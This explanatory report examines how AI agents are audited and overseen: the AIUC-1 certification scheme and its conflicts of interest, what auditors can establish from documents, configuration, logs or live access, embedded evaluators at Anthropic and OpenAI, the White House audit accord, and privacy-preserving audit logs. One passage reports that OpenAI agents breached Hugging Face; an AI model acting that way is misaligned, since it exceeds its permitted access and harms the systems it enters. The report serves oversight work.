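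AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that certification makes available. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser regards this combination of roles as the most consequential question about the scheme and cites another critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. A company that writes the standard can leave out requirements its customers would fail, and one that sells certificates loses income when an agent fails its tests.

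The closest precedent Zeltser gives is the credit rating business, in which companies that issue debt pay the agencies that rate it. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives AIUC the opposite incentive, because it loses money when a certified agent causes an insured loss. The reply has some force, since the rating agencies did not insure the bonds they rated. An insurer also learns from claims which agents cause harm, which an ordinary auditor rarely finds out.

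How much discipline this provides depends on the sums involved. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC earned 50,000 a year from certifying and insuring one agent, and a serious failure would cost it 1 million. Certifying the agent would be profitable as long as the yearly chance of such a failure stayed below 5 per cent. An insurer can reasonably accept that risk, but a law firm sending client papers through the agent might want a chance far below 5 per cent. The discipline is also weaker if AIUC passes much of the risk to other insurers, and it disappears if a vendor takes the certificate without the insurance. Some harms never become claims, such as a leak the client doesn't discover.

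The vendor also chooses its own audit firm. Zeltser notes that such firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" examinations have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Under AIUC-1, AIUC shares the work with Schellman or another audit firm, so a careless certificate would usually require both to be careless. But the audit firm needs AIUC's authorisation to do this work and the vendor's goodwill to be hired again, so it has little to gain from a dispute with either.

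### What accreditation adds

The three schemes a vendor is most likely to hold differ mainly in who supervises the examiner.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | International standards bodies | AICPA | AIUC |
| Who examines | A certification body | An accounting firm | An audit firm for evidence, AIUC for tests |
| Who issues the result | The certification body | The accounting firm | AIUC |
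| Who supervises the examiner | An accreditation body, such as ANAB | The accounting profession | AIUC supervises the audit firms; nobody accredits AIUC |
| Who chooses the examiner | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor chooses the audit firm |

Accreditation gives an outside body the power to act against a lax certifier, but it doesn't solve the problem that certifiers are paid by the companies they audit, since vendors also pay for ISO/IEC 42001 audits. ANAB could withdraw Schellman's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, whereas no outside body has that power over AIUC. Zeltser concludes that AIUC calls AIUC-1 a "standard" on its own authority. The AICPA's partnership with AIUC may eventually provide some supervision.

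Accreditation by an outside body doesn't widen what an audit covers, so a buyer today chooses between a well-supervised examination of the organisation and a less supervised test of the product. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both.

AIUC arguably counts as a third party in the ISO/IEC sense, since it doesn't use the agents it certifies. An insurer does have a financial stake in the result, which is a different interest from a user's, and a certificate should disclose it.

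### What each level of access allows an auditor to find

An independent auditor can still reach only the findings that the evidence allows. For the document agent, the possibilities run roughly as follows.

| What the auditor sees | What the auditor could establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the firm has an approval rule and a person responsible for it | Whether anyone follows the rule |
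| Configuration | Which folders, tools and addresses the agent can reach, and whether the approval step is on | Which emails went out, and whether the settings were the same in March |
| Sampled logs | A violation, if the sample contains one, or an upper limit on the violation rate | Whether every email complied |
| Full logs, with the gateway's and authorisation server's records | A verdict on each email in the period, and any gaps in the agent's own log | How the agent would react to an attack it has not met |
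| Live system | Whether the gate stops a planted leak and the log captures the attempt | What happened before the auditor arrived |

These levels aren't cumulative. An auditor with a week on the live system but no logs could learn a lot about the gate but nothing about what happened in March. Zhao similarly distinguishes the configuration before a run, the steps recorded during it, and the record of the finished run. Only someone who can watch a run can confirm that actions are logged as they happen.

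For sampled logs, the limit holds only if the auditor chooses the sample. If the firm chooses 300 runs and all are clean, the auditor learns only that at least 300 clean runs exist.

A lack of time limits an auditor as much as a lack of permission does. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to a model, information about it and time to work on it, and warn that evaluators of advanced models often get too little of all three, which makes their evaluations less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

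In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers got two days on site to investigate, later extended to six. They had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong or overconfident. An auditor given the full logs of a busy agent could also have to rely on AI analysis, which is a good reason to write rules that ordinary software can check.

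### Terms that AI developers have offered

Since September 2026, AI developers have been negotiating access with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company. These arrangements cover the developers' own models and safety work, so they differ from an audit of a law firm's document agent, but they show which terms a company under examination tries to keep control over.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which it says means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports the other two requirements: access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. METR keeps the team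 separate from colleagues on other Anthropic projects, who can't see its work.

Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its regulator or set the terms of the examination, the way Anthropic did with its evaluators.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced the company's assessors on 16 November, and OpenAI has a separate agreement with each of them. The terms of four of the arrangements differ a good deal.

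| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
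| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

The right to publish was the hardest term to settle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as of 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all of its discussions, though it does reserve the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

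Conversations with staff are restricted too. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's terms, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also stop it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

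OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Its assessors see much more than outsiders normally would, including material on unreleased models. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is not comparable to that, so the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise.

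An evaluator's independence depends on more than who pays it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consultancy each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs and facilities. But OpenAI still has considerable influence over Transluce, because it approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access.

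Transluce has negotiated two safeguards that would suit any audit of an agent. It will publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete, unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An auditor of the document agent could likewise list the records the firm withheld and give the full report to the firm's partners or its insurer.

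Redaction can still leave outsiders with little to check. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That review began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would help others to go faster. That may well be a good reason to withhold them, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

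### The 31 December deadline

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company is to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and create a board committee to consider the results. Eastland points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

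Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the White House announced in early December. The six companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then they are to announce how they will introduce controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a board committee should aim to meet by the same date to review compliance.

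The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before the criteria are due, and they will write the criteria themselves. This is workable because the auditor can spend January planning, and a rough first audit may be better than waiting for a good standard. But it means early audit reports from different companies probably won't be comparable. The dates also don't settle what the auditor may see or publish, the two points on which the embedded evaluators had to negotiate hardest.

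It isn't clear whether OpenAI's existing assessments count as audits under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links them to the accord. But thezvi objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is close to what the accord asks of an auditor. Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests comes closer to such a check than the work of Goodfire, the fourth assessor, whose main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

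The deadline does not apply to the firms that deploy agents. A law firm could use a model from one of the six companies in December and have nobody auditing its own permissions, gateway or logs.

### Full logs, privacy and trade secrets

The records that let an auditor settle the most claims are also the most intrusive. A full log of the document agent would contain the text of client papers, including people's names, and each employee's requests. It might also reveal the vendor's prompts and gate rules. Data-protection law limits how much of this a firm may keep and for how long, while the EU AI Act will set a minimum period for keeping the logs of high-risk systems.

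One compromise is for the auditor to read the full log and publish a redacted report. The auditor can then still find a violation, even if the public can't check the reasoning. If the firm redacts the log before handing it over, the auditor may miss the violation. The auditor could read the full log on the firm's premises, using the firm's equipment, and take away only findings. METR works in much this way at Anthropic.

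If the document agent's audit copied Anthropic's exclusions of customer data and legally privileged material, the auditor couldn't open the case papers to judge whether a summary was accurate. The auditor could still check the March claim about approvals, which requires only a few fields, such as the recipient and the time.

Even those few fields identify people. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers in audit records as keyed hashes. An ordinary hash protects an email address poorly, because anyone can hash a few thousand likely addresses and look for a match. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so only someone with the key can test guesses this way.

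Suppose the gateway uses one key to turn the lawyer's address into the tag 4f and a journalist's into b2. (Real tags are much longer.) The firm uses the same key to convert its approved list, which then contains only 4f. If the auditor finds b2 in the delivery log, they know an email went to an unapproved address, without learning whose it was. To check that the firm converted the list honestly, the auditor can pick a few tags at random and watch the firm reveal the addresses and recompute the tags.

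Tags show only whether two values are the same, so a rule about every address at a rival firm would need a separate tag for the part after the @ sign. A stray capital letter changes the tag, so the software has to standardise addresses before tagging them. The firm still holds the key and can link every tag back to a person, so it will usually have to keep treating the tags as personal data.

Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping whatever a reviewer has to read in full, such as tool arguments and raw transcripts, outside the hash chain in a store with encryption or strict access controls. Each entry in the chain would hold a hash of the text and a pointer to it. The firm could then delete the text when its retention period ends and still verify the chain, but nobody could check afterwards whether the agent had followed a rule that depends on what the text meant.

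Agents with long-term memory make deletion harder. If text from a session enters the agent's memory, Shah and Kathrotia would keep the session for as long as the memory exists, so that an investigator can trace where the memory came from. The firm would then have to keep some transcripts indefinitely if the agent's memories are never deleted. A firm with a strict deletion schedule would have to delete the memories too.

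The most economical compromise is to record only the fields a rule needs, as Zhao recommends for the second record. This works well for rules the firm has already written, but a firm that adds a rule next year may find that this year's records lack the fields needed to check it. Some existing logs leave out too much. In a study described by Shah and Kathrotia, which replayed existing agent logs through a monitor, the logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so for rules about the order of events the monitor could only flag risky types of action. Approvals and times take up little space and reveal little about a client, so a firm trying to protect privacy should cut the text of the papers first.
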